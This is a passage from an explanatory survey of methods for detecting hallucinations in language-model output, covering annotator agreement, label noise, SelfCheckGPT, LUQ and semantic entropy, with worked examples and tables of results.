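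With this help, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. It flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted content and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%. The small Llama 3.1 8B model stayed at about 61%, so a judge seems to need a certain level of ability to use the examples. More examples mainly helped the judges miss fewer hallucinations.

The examples could help by showing what annotators count as an error. They may also reveal where the error is, because different models often go wrong at the same place in a passage. Some FaithBench passages were written to cause a particular mistake, such as merging two people with the same profession. On answers to questions in RAGTruth, the gain was smaller, from 81.6% to 85.4%.

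FaithJudge relies on human-marked summaries of the same article, which limits where it can be used. A leaderboard can reuse the same articles for years, so it is worth paying people to mark ten summaries of each. But a company checking a chatbot's answers about a new document has no marked examples of that document. Even on FaithBench, the judge handled the middle labels poorly, flagging 34 of the 84 benign summaries and 38 of the 67 questionable ones.

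### How often do human readers agree?

Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with kappa or alpha, which subtract the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.80 in four of the six sets that Laban and colleagues collected. The remaining two had no score because only one person labelled each summary in one set, and the FactCC team labelled the other themselves after crowd workers failed to agree.

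On *FaithBench*, agreement between annotators was 0.75 when only consistent and unwanted summaries were counted. It was 0.68 when benign summaries were grouped with the consistent ones, and 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third category. The annotators had discussed their differences before the round that produced these figures. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was as low as 0 in some batches, even though most of the annotators were experts.

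Experts did not always agree with each other. For the long-document datasets they used, Zhong and Litman list agreement of 0.17 between two attorneys who read summaries of legislation and 0.11 between two doctors who read summaries of medical papers. Crowd workers who judged short clauses in summaries of stories reached 0.74.

The low figures for experts need careful interpretation because kappa falls when errors are rare. Suppose two readers each flag five sentences out of 100 and have only one in common. They agree on 92 sentences, the one they both flagged and the 91 that neither did. By chance they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16. The readers agree that most sentences are fine but mostly disagree about which ones are wrong, which is what a checker's developer needs to know.

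Checkers also raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Annotators marked 392 of UniSumEval's 5,299 sentences as wrong. FineSurE, a checker that prompts a language model to look for specific types of error, flagged 1,129. According to Zhong and Litman's figures, it found about 73% of the errors, but roughly three-quarters of its flags were on sentences that annotators had marked as consistent. This suggests that the checker flags too many sentences, though the annotators may also have missed errors, since the documents ran to thousands of words.

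### When people look again

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility on short news summaries. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from the QAGS study and 1,600 from SummEval. Each model gave a reason and quoted the words it objected to. Two people then reviewed cases where the original label and the two models did not all agree, including all 41 from QAGS and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval.

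The reviewers mostly found that the original annotators had missed errors. They agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models flagged a summary that the annotators had passed, and in 27 of the 40 where both models passed a summary that the annotators had failed. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on the QAGS summaries rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. On SummEval, the gains were about four points for Gemini and two for GPT-5 Mini, partly extrapolated from the 100 reviewed cases.

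The true gains are probably smaller. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding. They accepted 43 out of 44 objections, which suggests that the reasons sometimes persuaded them when they shouldn't have. The reviewers also didn't check any label that both models agreed with, so a mistake shared by the annotators and the models still counts as correct. A fairer test would have included some of those labels and hidden the models' reasons.

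But there is independent evidence that some labels are wrong. Zhong and Litman cite work by Laban and others which found that at least 6% of AggreFact's labels were reversed. A perfect checker would agree with at most 94% of the labels, so a difference of one or two points between checkers would mean very little.

### Do annotators average?

An annotator who must give a whole summary one label may label it consistent because most of it is right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) looked for this tendency in four widely used datasets.

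Suppose each sentence in a summary is correctly labeled 1 if it is faithful and 0 if it is unfaithful. The strict rule gives the summary the minimum of these labels, so one unfaithful sentence makes it 0. Judging by overall impression is more like taking their mean. If one of three sentences is unfaithful, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. Zhang and colleagues had five open language models label every sentence, then tested whether the minimum or the mean correlated better with the human label for the whole summary.

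The two rules are hard to tell apart. Suppose annotators apply the strict rule perfectly and each sentence is faithful with probability p, independently of the others. Zhang and colleagues show that the labels' correlation with the mean is then

ρ = √[M × p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))]

With three sentences and p = 0.9, the correlation with the mean is √(2.43/2.71), or 0.95, while the correlation with the minimum is 1. A few mistakes by the judging model could reverse this order, because a single false flag turns the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only slightly. The researchers therefore calculated how many mistakes the comparison could tolerate. For the CNN summaries in AggreFact, the limit was 17.5% of sentences. In a hand check of 492 sentences from all four datasets, every model's error rate was below the limit that applied.

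The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five models on two of the datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. The clearest result came from HaluEval, where the best model's correlation was 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. But HaluEval is weak evidence of annotators' habits. ChatGPT wrote its hallucinated summaries, and its faithful ones are the newspapers' own reference summaries, so the labels mostly reflect how its developers built the set. The calculation also assumes that the models wrongly flag a good sentence as often as they wrongly pass a bad one. If they flag too many sentences, as checkers did on long documents, the mean could correlate better even if people don't average.

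The hand audit is stronger evidence that the labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues reviewed sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had labelled faithful. Excluding HaluEval, 37 of the 51 sentences were unfaithful. The annotators may have noticed these errors and excused them, or they may have missed them. The audit can't show which, but requiring a label for every sentence would help in either case.

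Labels of this kind also favour checkers that miss errors. SummaC's basic method averages its sentence scores, so a summary with an invented lake can pass if the rest is accurate. If annotators pass the same summary, the method counts as correct and a stricter checker that found the lake counts as wrong.

### Weak checkers, noisy labels or an unclear standard?

Noisy labels probably explain much of the remaining disagreement between the best judges and human readers on short news summaries. In Atasoy and colleagues' study, Gemini's error rate on the QAGS summaries fell from 12.3% to 3.8% when people reconsidered the disputed labels. Even if half of that fall came from persuasion, about a third of the model's apparent errors were mistakes in the labels.

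Benign cases would remain disputed even with better annotators, because most datasets are vague about the rule for labelling them. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) created such cases by taking correct summaries and adding either a true description of something mentioned, such as that Belfast is a city in the United Kingdom, or a false one, such as that it is in America. They asked language models to sort summaries into those with no addition, a true addition or a false one. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for guessing, and looking up evidence raised it only to 0.50. The true additions caused most of the difficulty, because the models' knowledge interfered with their reading of the source.

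Human readers have the same trouble. In one of Zhong and Litman's examples, GPT-4 wrote that a story's themes include isolation and the ethics of colonisation. Annotators marked the sentence as an error because the story never names its themes, but most of the checkers passed it, and many readers would call it a fair summary. A more capable checker cannot resolve that disagreement until someone decides whether a summary may include interpretation.

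Checkers miss even some clear errors. In another of their examples, a summary calls the character Starrett Blade a space pirate, when Blade actually hunts pirates. The story opens with Blade trapped by a feared pirate and makes Blade's role clear only later. Only two of the checkers noticed the mistake. On FaithBench, o3-mini missed nearly one in five unwanted hallucinations, even with the ambiguous cases removed and after seeing the marked examples. Weak checking therefore matters most for fluent summaries by modern models, where an error may depend on several distant passages. The strongest judges in these tests date from 2025, and newer models may well catch more of these errors. To find out, researchers would need new labels for each sentence from people who have a written rule about background knowledge and have not seen the judges' answers.

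## How can an answer be checked when there is no source?

When a chatbot answers from memory, a checker can ask it the same question several more times and use the extra answers in place of a source. On biographies written by GPT-3, the best version of this method performed fairly close to checking against Wikipedia. In this section, hallucination means a false statement.

### Self-consistency decoding

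Researchers first compared a model's answers in order to choose between them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, started with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Their method, self-consistency decoding, adds a vote:

1. Give the model the question and the worked examples.
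2. Sample several solutions (40 in the main tests).
3. Take the final answer from each solution and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the most frequent answer.

Given final answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns the most common one, which is the a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

One test problem describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The method assumes that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

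On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the vote helped every model that Wang and colleagues tried:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain. Weighting each vote by the solution's length-adjusted probability under the model made almost no difference (74.1% for PaLM). The model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions, so how often an answer appeared was more informative than how probable it was.

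The gains are smaller for models that make few mistakes. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, sampled up to 20 solutions from Gemini 2.5 models and had another model pick the most consistent answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, or one more correct answer out of 250, for about 20 times as many tokens. On the mathematics test MATH-500, 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 98% to 99.6%, which removed four-fifths of its errors, though it had made at most ten.

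The share of errors removed is a fairer measure when models start with different accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) used it to compare eight smaller open models. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reason at length before answering and for models that don't.

Self-consistency decoding returns an answer to every question, whether 39 of the 40 samples agree or only five do, so it doesn't detect errors. It also compares only the final answers. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the question is whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US city called Albany. One sampled solution correctly answered no, but the two population figures in its reasoning were slightly wrong. This solution contributes a correct vote, but a hallucination detector should flag its figures.

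Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples that gave the most common answer was closely related to accuracy on GSM8K. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. They also said the method could work for open-ended text if there were a good way to tell whether two texts agree or contradict each other.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a detector for longer answers on the assumption that facts a model has learned will recur across its samples, while invented ones will vary. In their example, a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because its training data probably mentioned Messi many times. After "John Smith is a", no profession stands out, so one sample may make Smith a lawyer and the next a carpenter. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification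 for Large Language Models* (2025) tested mathematical versions of this assumption on eight datasets, covering question answering, summarisation and database queries, and found support for it.

SelfCheckGPT needs only the text of the answers. It therefore works with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities, and on topics for which there is no database to consult. It takes the answer to be checked, which Manakul and colleagues generated at temperature 0, and draws 20 more at temperature 1. It then compares each sentence of the first answer with every sample, and a higher score means that the sentence is more likely to be a hallucination. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison:

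| Variant | How it scores a sentence | Origin of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | Finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages the similarities and subtracts the result from 1 | a general score for comparing texts |
| Questions | Writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answers them from the first answer and from each sample, and counts mismatches | MQAG, the same team's checker for summaries |
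| Word frequencies | Counts words across all the answers and scores the sentence by its rarest word | new |
| Entailment | Averages the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence | entailment models, already in use for summaries |
| Prompting | Asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, with 0 for yes and 1 for no | language-model judges, already in use for summaries |

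The variants based on questions, entailment and prompting check an answer against each sample as if the sample were a source. Multiple-choice questions avoid a problem that QAGS had with summaries, where two correct answers could fail to match because they were worded differently, since both answers now come from the same list of options.

The word-frequency variant, unlike the others, combines all the samples. If "botanist" appears in 18 of 20 samples and "1913" appears only in the answer being checked, the sentence containing "1913" gets a high score. This method takes almost no computing time but can't recognise a paraphrase.

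### The entailment variant, step by step

An entailment model gives each pair of texts three raw scores, one each for entailment, neutrality and contradiction. SelfCheckGPT ignores the neutral score and converts the others into a probability. For a sentence r, a sampled passage S, an entailment score zₑ and a contradiction score z꜀, the formula is:

P(contradict | r, S) = exp(z꜀) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z꜀))

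The sentence's score is the average over the N samples:

score(r) = (1/N) × Σ P(contradict | r, Sₙ)

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot about the Velden Museum without supplying a document, and the answer includes the sentence "The Velden Museum opened in 1913." Four more samples might give these results, with invented raw scores:

| Relevant part of the sampled passage | zₑ | z꜀ | P(contradict) |
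|---|---|---|---|
| The museum, which opened in 1913, was founded by a botanist. | 3 | −1 | 0.02 |
| The Velden Museum first opened its doors in 1931. | −2 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Opened in 1926, the museum is known for its ferns. | −2 | 2 | 0.98 |
| The Velden Museum stands beside a lake. | −1 | 0 | 0.73 |

The score is (0.02 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.73) / 4, or 0.68, which suggests that the year is doubtful. The sentence would get the same score even if the museum really opened in 1913.

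The last row shows a weakness in the formula. The passage about the lake does not include when the museum opened, so the entailment model should give it a high neutral score, say 4. With all three scores included, the probability of contradiction would be 0.02. Without the neutral score it is 0.73, because the formula divides all the probability between two unlikely options. If the two small scores were swapped, it would be 0.27. Samples that omit the relevant fact therefore add noise, and this will happen more often as answers get longer and more varied.

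### The test on GPT-3's biographies

No suitable test set existed, so Manakul and colleagues made one. They chose 238 subjects, nearly all of them people, from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. They drew only on the longest fifth of the articles, to avoid very obscure subjects, and had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about each. Annotators then labelled the 1,908 sentences:

- Major inaccurate (761 sentences, 39.9%): the whole sentence is hallucinated.
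- Minor inaccurate (631 sentences, 33.1%): some of the information is wrong, but the sentence is related to the topic.
- Accurate (516 sentences, 27.0%).

Only 201 sentences had two annotators. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60 on the three labels and 0.75 on whether a sentence was accurate. When they disagreed, the worse label counted.

The first three columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve. Because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate, scoring sentences at random gives 0.73 for finding them. The column for major errors leaves out 32 passages that were entirely invented. The last column gives the correlation between each passage's average score and its average human label.

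| Method | Inaccurate sentences | Major errors | Accurate sentences | Whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.730 | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.540 | 0.57 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.820 | 0.460 | 0.442 | 0.58 |
| Questions | 0.843 | 0.401 | 0.481 | 0.61 |
| Word frequencies | 0.856 | 0.410 | 0.585 | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 0.925 | 0.452 | 0.661 | 0.74 |
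| Prompting | 0.934 | 0.532 | 0.671 | 0.78 |

The prompting variant scores 0.934 for inaccurate sentences, about three-quarters of the way from random scoring to a perfect 1. For major errors it scores 0.532, only a third of the way from the random score of 0.297 to 1. The second result is closer to what a user needs, because a serious error in a mostly sound passage is harder to recognise than a passage that is entirely invented.

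GPT-3's own token probabilities, where accessible, worked about as well as embedding similarity and required no sampling. Probabilities from another model, LLaMA, worked much less well. The correlation for whole passages fell from 0.57 to 0.22, probably because LLaMA assigned low probability to GPT-3's wording even when the facts were right.

Manakul and colleagues also tested how well the samples replace a source by using the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead. For the prompting variant, the passage correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86 and the score for major errors from 0.532 to 0.653, while the score for inaccurate sentences hardly changed. A real source is clearly better, but GPT-3's other answers gave much of the same information. The word-frequency variant's correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.29 because one paragraph contains too few words to estimate word frequencies.

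These results come from one model, long since replaced, and one kind of text. A person has only one birthplace and date of birth, so conflicting samples are easy to spot in a biography. The method might do worse on open-ended subjects, where good answers can differ. In Li, Fang and colleagues' *OpenHalDet* (2026), which covers many more tasks, the entailment variant's AUROC ranges from about 0.50 to 0.81.

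### How many samples are enough, and what do they cost?

More samples improved every variant, but each additional one helped less. The word-frequency variant needed the most samples before its results levelled off. With ChatGPT as the judge, the prompting variant's passage correlation was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20, so a developer could use four-fifths fewer samples with very little loss in correlation.

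The method is expensive because the judge has to compare every sentence with every sample. Checking 1,908 sentences against 20 samples takes 38,160 comparisons, which Manakul and colleagues estimated would cost about $200 with GPT-3 or $20 with ChatGPT. Generating the 4,760 sampled passages would have added roughly $18 at GPT-3's price. Much cheaper models are now available, but a user still has to wait for the extra answers and the checks.

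GPT-3 could also judge its own text, with a correlation of 0.73 from four samples. It disagreed with ChatGPT on 18% of individual verdicts, even though both were given the same sentence and sample. Averaging over sentences and samples hides much of this disagreement. Manakul and colleagues suggest the entailment variant as the most practical compromise, since a small classifier can do all the comparisons.

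Developers who run their own models can avoid repeated sampling by training a classifier on the model's internal activations. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, found that such classifiers did better than SelfCheckGPT's word-frequency variant and another sampling method in tests covering English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. But the classifiers need labelled examples, and they did poorly when trained only on English and tested on another language.

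### LUQ: one score for a long answer

SelfCheckGPT scores the sentences of one particular answer. A developer may instead want to know how uncertain the model is about the question as a whole, for instance to decide whether to show any answer. Earlier methods for this compared complete answers, which worked when an answer was two or three words long. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, found that answers of 200 words or more tend to look similar when compared as wholes, even if their details conflict. LUQ (short for "long-text uncertainty quantification") therefore splits the answers into sentences:

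1. Draw several answers to the question.
2. For each sentence in an answer, use an entailment model to estimate the probability that another answer supports it. As in SelfCheckGPT, leave out the neutral score.
3. Average these probabilities over all the sentences and all the other answers to get the answer's confidence, C.
4. Average 1 − C over all the answers to get the uncertainty, U.

Suppose three answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The uncertainty is then (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.3. SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant would give 0.1 when checking the first answer and 0.6 when checking the third.

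This averaging is the only real difference between the two formulas. Without the neutral score, the probabilities of entailment and contradiction add up to 1, so 1 minus the probability of entailment is the probability of contradiction, which is what SelfCheckGPT calculates. Irrelevant answers are therefore as much of a problem for LUQ as for SelfCheckGPT, even though Zhang and colleagues say they measure entailment instead of contradiction because an irrelevant answer contradicts nothing.

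LUQ has two variants that need more computation. LUQ-Pair compares each sentence with every sentence in the other answer and keeps the highest score, as SummaC does with a source. LUQ-Atomic first has ChatGPT break the answer into individual facts. For 11 answers of ten sentences each, LUQ makes 1,100 comparisons, LUQ-Pair makes 11,000, and SelfCheckGPT makes 100.

Zhang and colleagues tested all of these on biographies generated by six models. They measured accuracy with FActScore, an automatic tool that splits a biography into facts and checks them against Wikipedia. The correlations in the table are negative because higher uncertainty should go with fewer correct facts.

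| Model | Correct facts | SelfCheckGPT, entailment | LUQ | LUQ-Pair | LUQ-Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | −0.531 | −0.604 | −0.613 | −0.635 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.3% | −0.651 | −0.713 | −0.728 | −0.756 |
| Yi-34B | 55.7% | −0.703 | −0.738 | −0.761 | −0.796 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 47.2% | −0.756 | −0.776 | −0.805 | −0.836 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43.2% | −0.845 | −0.851 | −0.861 | −0.872 |
| Vicuna-33B | 42.5% | −0.668 | −0.718 | −0.729 | −0.757 |

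LUQ improves on SelfCheckGPT for every model, though by less than 0.01 for Gemini. LUQ-Atomic does best, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the comparison may favour it because both it and FActScore use ChatGPT to split text into facts. *AGSC* (2026) also reports that LUQ-Atomic generally beats LUQ, and that every method it tested did worse on LongFact, a set of questions on more varied topics. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) similarly adapts SelfCheckGPT to check single facts instead of sentences.

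All the methods did worst on GPT-4, the most accurate of the six models. GPT-4 declined to answer about 13% of the questions, mostly those about little-known people, and the test excluded these. Its remaining answers were mostly accurate and consistent, which left little variation for a detector to explain. The few errors a strong model makes are therefore the hardest for these methods to find.

At a low sampling temperature, the answers are too alike to reveal much, and at a very high one, they no longer support even true sentences. Scores also differ between models, so Zhang and colleagues advise developers to set a separate threshold for each model and task.

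A developer can set a threshold on the uncertainty score and withhold any answer that exceeds it. Withholding the most uncertain 15% of answers raised the share of correct facts from 68.3% to 75.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 42.5% to 47.5% for Vicuna. The developer can also use the scores to choose which of several models should answer. Choosing the least uncertain of Tulu, Gemini and Vicuna for each question gave 52.8% correct facts, compared with 47.2% for Tulu alone.

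### Why agreement does not establish truth

Variation between samples is a reason to doubt an answer, but it doesn't prove an error. Ten accurate descriptions of a museum may each mention something different, and a true detail that appears in only one of them will look suspicious. Checks that compare meanings, such as semantic entropy, reduce false alarms caused by differences in wording, but they cannot help when the other samples leave the detail out.

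Agreement is harder to interpret because its value as evidence depends on how often false claims recur. Suppose that 90% of true claims recur across the samples and 30% of false ones do. If half of all claims are true, then 75% of the recurring claims are true. In the GPT-3 biographies, only 27% of sentences were accurate. If the same share of claims were true here, only 53% of the recurring claims would be true. If false claims recurred as often as true ones, agreement would provide no evidence that a claim is true.

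On hard questions, agreement among a model's answers can be nearly useless as a sign that they are correct. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two small models for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most frequent answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 25% for random guessing.

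Voting over 64 samples was less likely than a single sample to give the correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Suppose a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 50% of the time. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time, because more samples make the model's most common answer more likely to win. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen, because accuracy rose more on the questions where voting helped than it fell on the others. The models were weak and couldn't answer most of the questions. Wang and colleagues found that agreement correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, where the problems were much easier.

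A model can also be consistently wrong because of what it has learned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has learned more false than true information about a person may write a false biography with low uncertainty. In the extreme case, called a self-consistent error, the model gives the same wrong answer each time, so a check based on variation cannot detect it. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes missing high-certainty hallucinations as a general weakness of detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty.

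Reasoning before answering may make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else about the model. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same. If three wrong answers are "1913" and a fourth is "1920", three of the six pairs match, so the chance is 0.5. On MATH-500, switching reasoning on raised the average chance from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model, and the average rose in all ten comparisons across the two models and five test sets. Reasoning also reduced errors. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over the same ten comparisons. A user would therefore see fewer errors, but repeated sampling would be less likely to expose those that remained.

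## How is agreement in meaning measured?

Semantic entropy groups a model's sampled answers by meaning, then measures how widely they spread across the groups. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, where hallucination meant a false statement, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.79. The same kind of calculation on wordings instead of meanings scored 0.69.

### Why the spread of wordings overstates doubt

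Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n outcomes are equally likely.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) show in *Semantic Uncertainty* that entropy calculated directly from the probabilities of a language model's answers is misleading, because it counts different wordings of the same answer as separate answers. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now gives Paris with probability 0.9. Adding the two Paris probabilities before calculating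 the entropy gives 0.33.

Longer answers make the problem worse because a sentence has many more paraphrases than a single word. A model that always dates a museum to 1931 may never use the same sentence twice. Its entropy over wordings could then be as high as that of a model that gives a different year each time.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar therefore calculate the entropy over meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a revised version of the method in *Nature*. It has four steps:

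1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get the probability of that meaning.
4. Calculate the entropy over the meanings.

For a question x, an answer s and a meaning c, steps 3 and 4 are:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s that have meaning c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the meanings c

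Step 2 requires entailment in both directions because a precise answer entails a vaguer one, but not the reverse. The entailment model receives the question with each answer, since "In 1931" is not a complete statement by itself. To save time, the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

Suppose five samples answer the question "When did the Velden Museum open?" as follows:

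- It opened in 1931.
- The museum first opened its doors in 1931.
- The opening year was 1931.
- The Velden Museum opened in 1913.
- In 1928.

All five wordings differ, so each has a share of 0.2 and the entropy over wordings is ln 5, or 1.61. Grouping the answers by meaning gives:

| Meaning | Answers | Share, p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1913 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1928 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

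The entropy over meanings is the sum of the last column, 0.95. If all five answers had given 1931, the entropy over meanings would have been 0, while the entropy over wordings would still have been 1.61.

This calculation, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, only counts answers, so it works even when a model's token probabilities are unavailable. Their standard version uses those probabilities. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer, so they use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. They acknowledge that this adjustment has little theoretical justification. The adjusted values can add up to more than 1, so they divide each group's total by the total for all groups.

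If the three answers that give 1931 have adjusted probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the other two have 0.4 and 0.2, the groups' shares are 0.8, 0.13 and 0.07. The entropy is then 0.63 instead of 0.95, because the model gave the other two answers lower probabilities. In practice, the two versions performed about equally well.

Kuhn and colleagues had estimated the entropy more crudely, averaging −ln p over the groups with equal weight, so a meaning that appeared once counted as much as one that appeared eight times. The *Nature* version weights each group by its probability, as the formula requires.

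Like LUQ, semantic entropy gives one score per question, so the correct answers in the Velden example get the same score as the wrong ones.

### The first tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models. With the largest model they used, which had 30 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, which asks about a passage given to the model. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 3.9 meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, so grouping the samples by meaning accounted for most of the method's performance there. On CoQA, the count alone reached only 0.66.

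Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test with six models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. The models answered 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia (TriviaQA), Wikipedia (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), Google searches (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic (SVAMP). Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages.

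For each question, they sampled ten one-sentence answers at temperature 1 and used GPT-3.5 to group them. They also generated one answer at temperature 0.1, and GPT-4 marked it against the reference answer. The detectors had to predict whether the temperature-0.1 answer was wrong. The table gives the averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | How it scores an answer | AUROC |
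|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | spread of ten samples over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | shows the model its own samples and up to 20 marked examples, then asks whether its main answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | spread of ten samples over wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | a classifier trained on right and wrong answers, which reads the model's internal values | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size tested. The method needs no labeled examples. Embedding regression does, and it got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. P(True) improved with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller for today's much stronger models.

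As with LUQ, a developer can use the score to decide which questions the model should decline. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If it declines the 20 with the highest entropy, and five of those would have been right, its accuracy on the rest rises to 55 out of 80, or 69%. The *Nature* study calls this accuracy on the remaining questions "rejection accuracy", and summarises it by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions declined. Semantic entropy had the largest area of the methods in the table.

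*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports averages over the same five datasets. For Llama 2 70B, the area was 0.68 with semantic entropy and 0.66 with entropy over wordings. For Falcon 40B, the figures were 0.66 and 0.62. Grouping answers by meaning thus added two to five percentage points of accuracy over using the simpler score to decide when to decline.

### Confabulation

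Farquhar and colleagues do not aim to detect every false statement. Their target is what they call confabulation, a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change it. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes correctly gave KRAS G12C and sometimes gave KRAS G12D, although the prompt was the same each time. (Kim and colleagues later used the same word for errors that persist across many phrasings of a question, which is nearly the opposite.)

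The definition leaves out three kinds of error. A model may repeat a misconception from its training data, give a false answer because training rewarded it for doing so, or reason wrongly in the same way each time. When a model repeats such an error across its sampled answers, semantic entropy can't detect it.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* reports a common explanation that models confabulate because training rewards fluent answers more than admitting ignorance, which leads them to answer even when a question goes beyond what they have learned.

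In the *Nature* test, every wrong answer counted as an error to detect, whether or not it was a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a major share of all errors, because embedding regression did worse than their method even though it can in principle detect other kinds of error. That inference is weak, because a simple classifier trained on a few hundred questions could do worse for many other reasons.

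### Turning a biography into questions

Two accurate biographies rarely entail each other, because each contains facts that the other leaves out. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, since the new sentence may describe the person's family where the old one described a career. SelfCheckGPT has a similar difficulty with samples that omit the relevant fact. Farquhar and colleagues instead ask about each claim directly:

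1. A language model splits the biography into separate claims.
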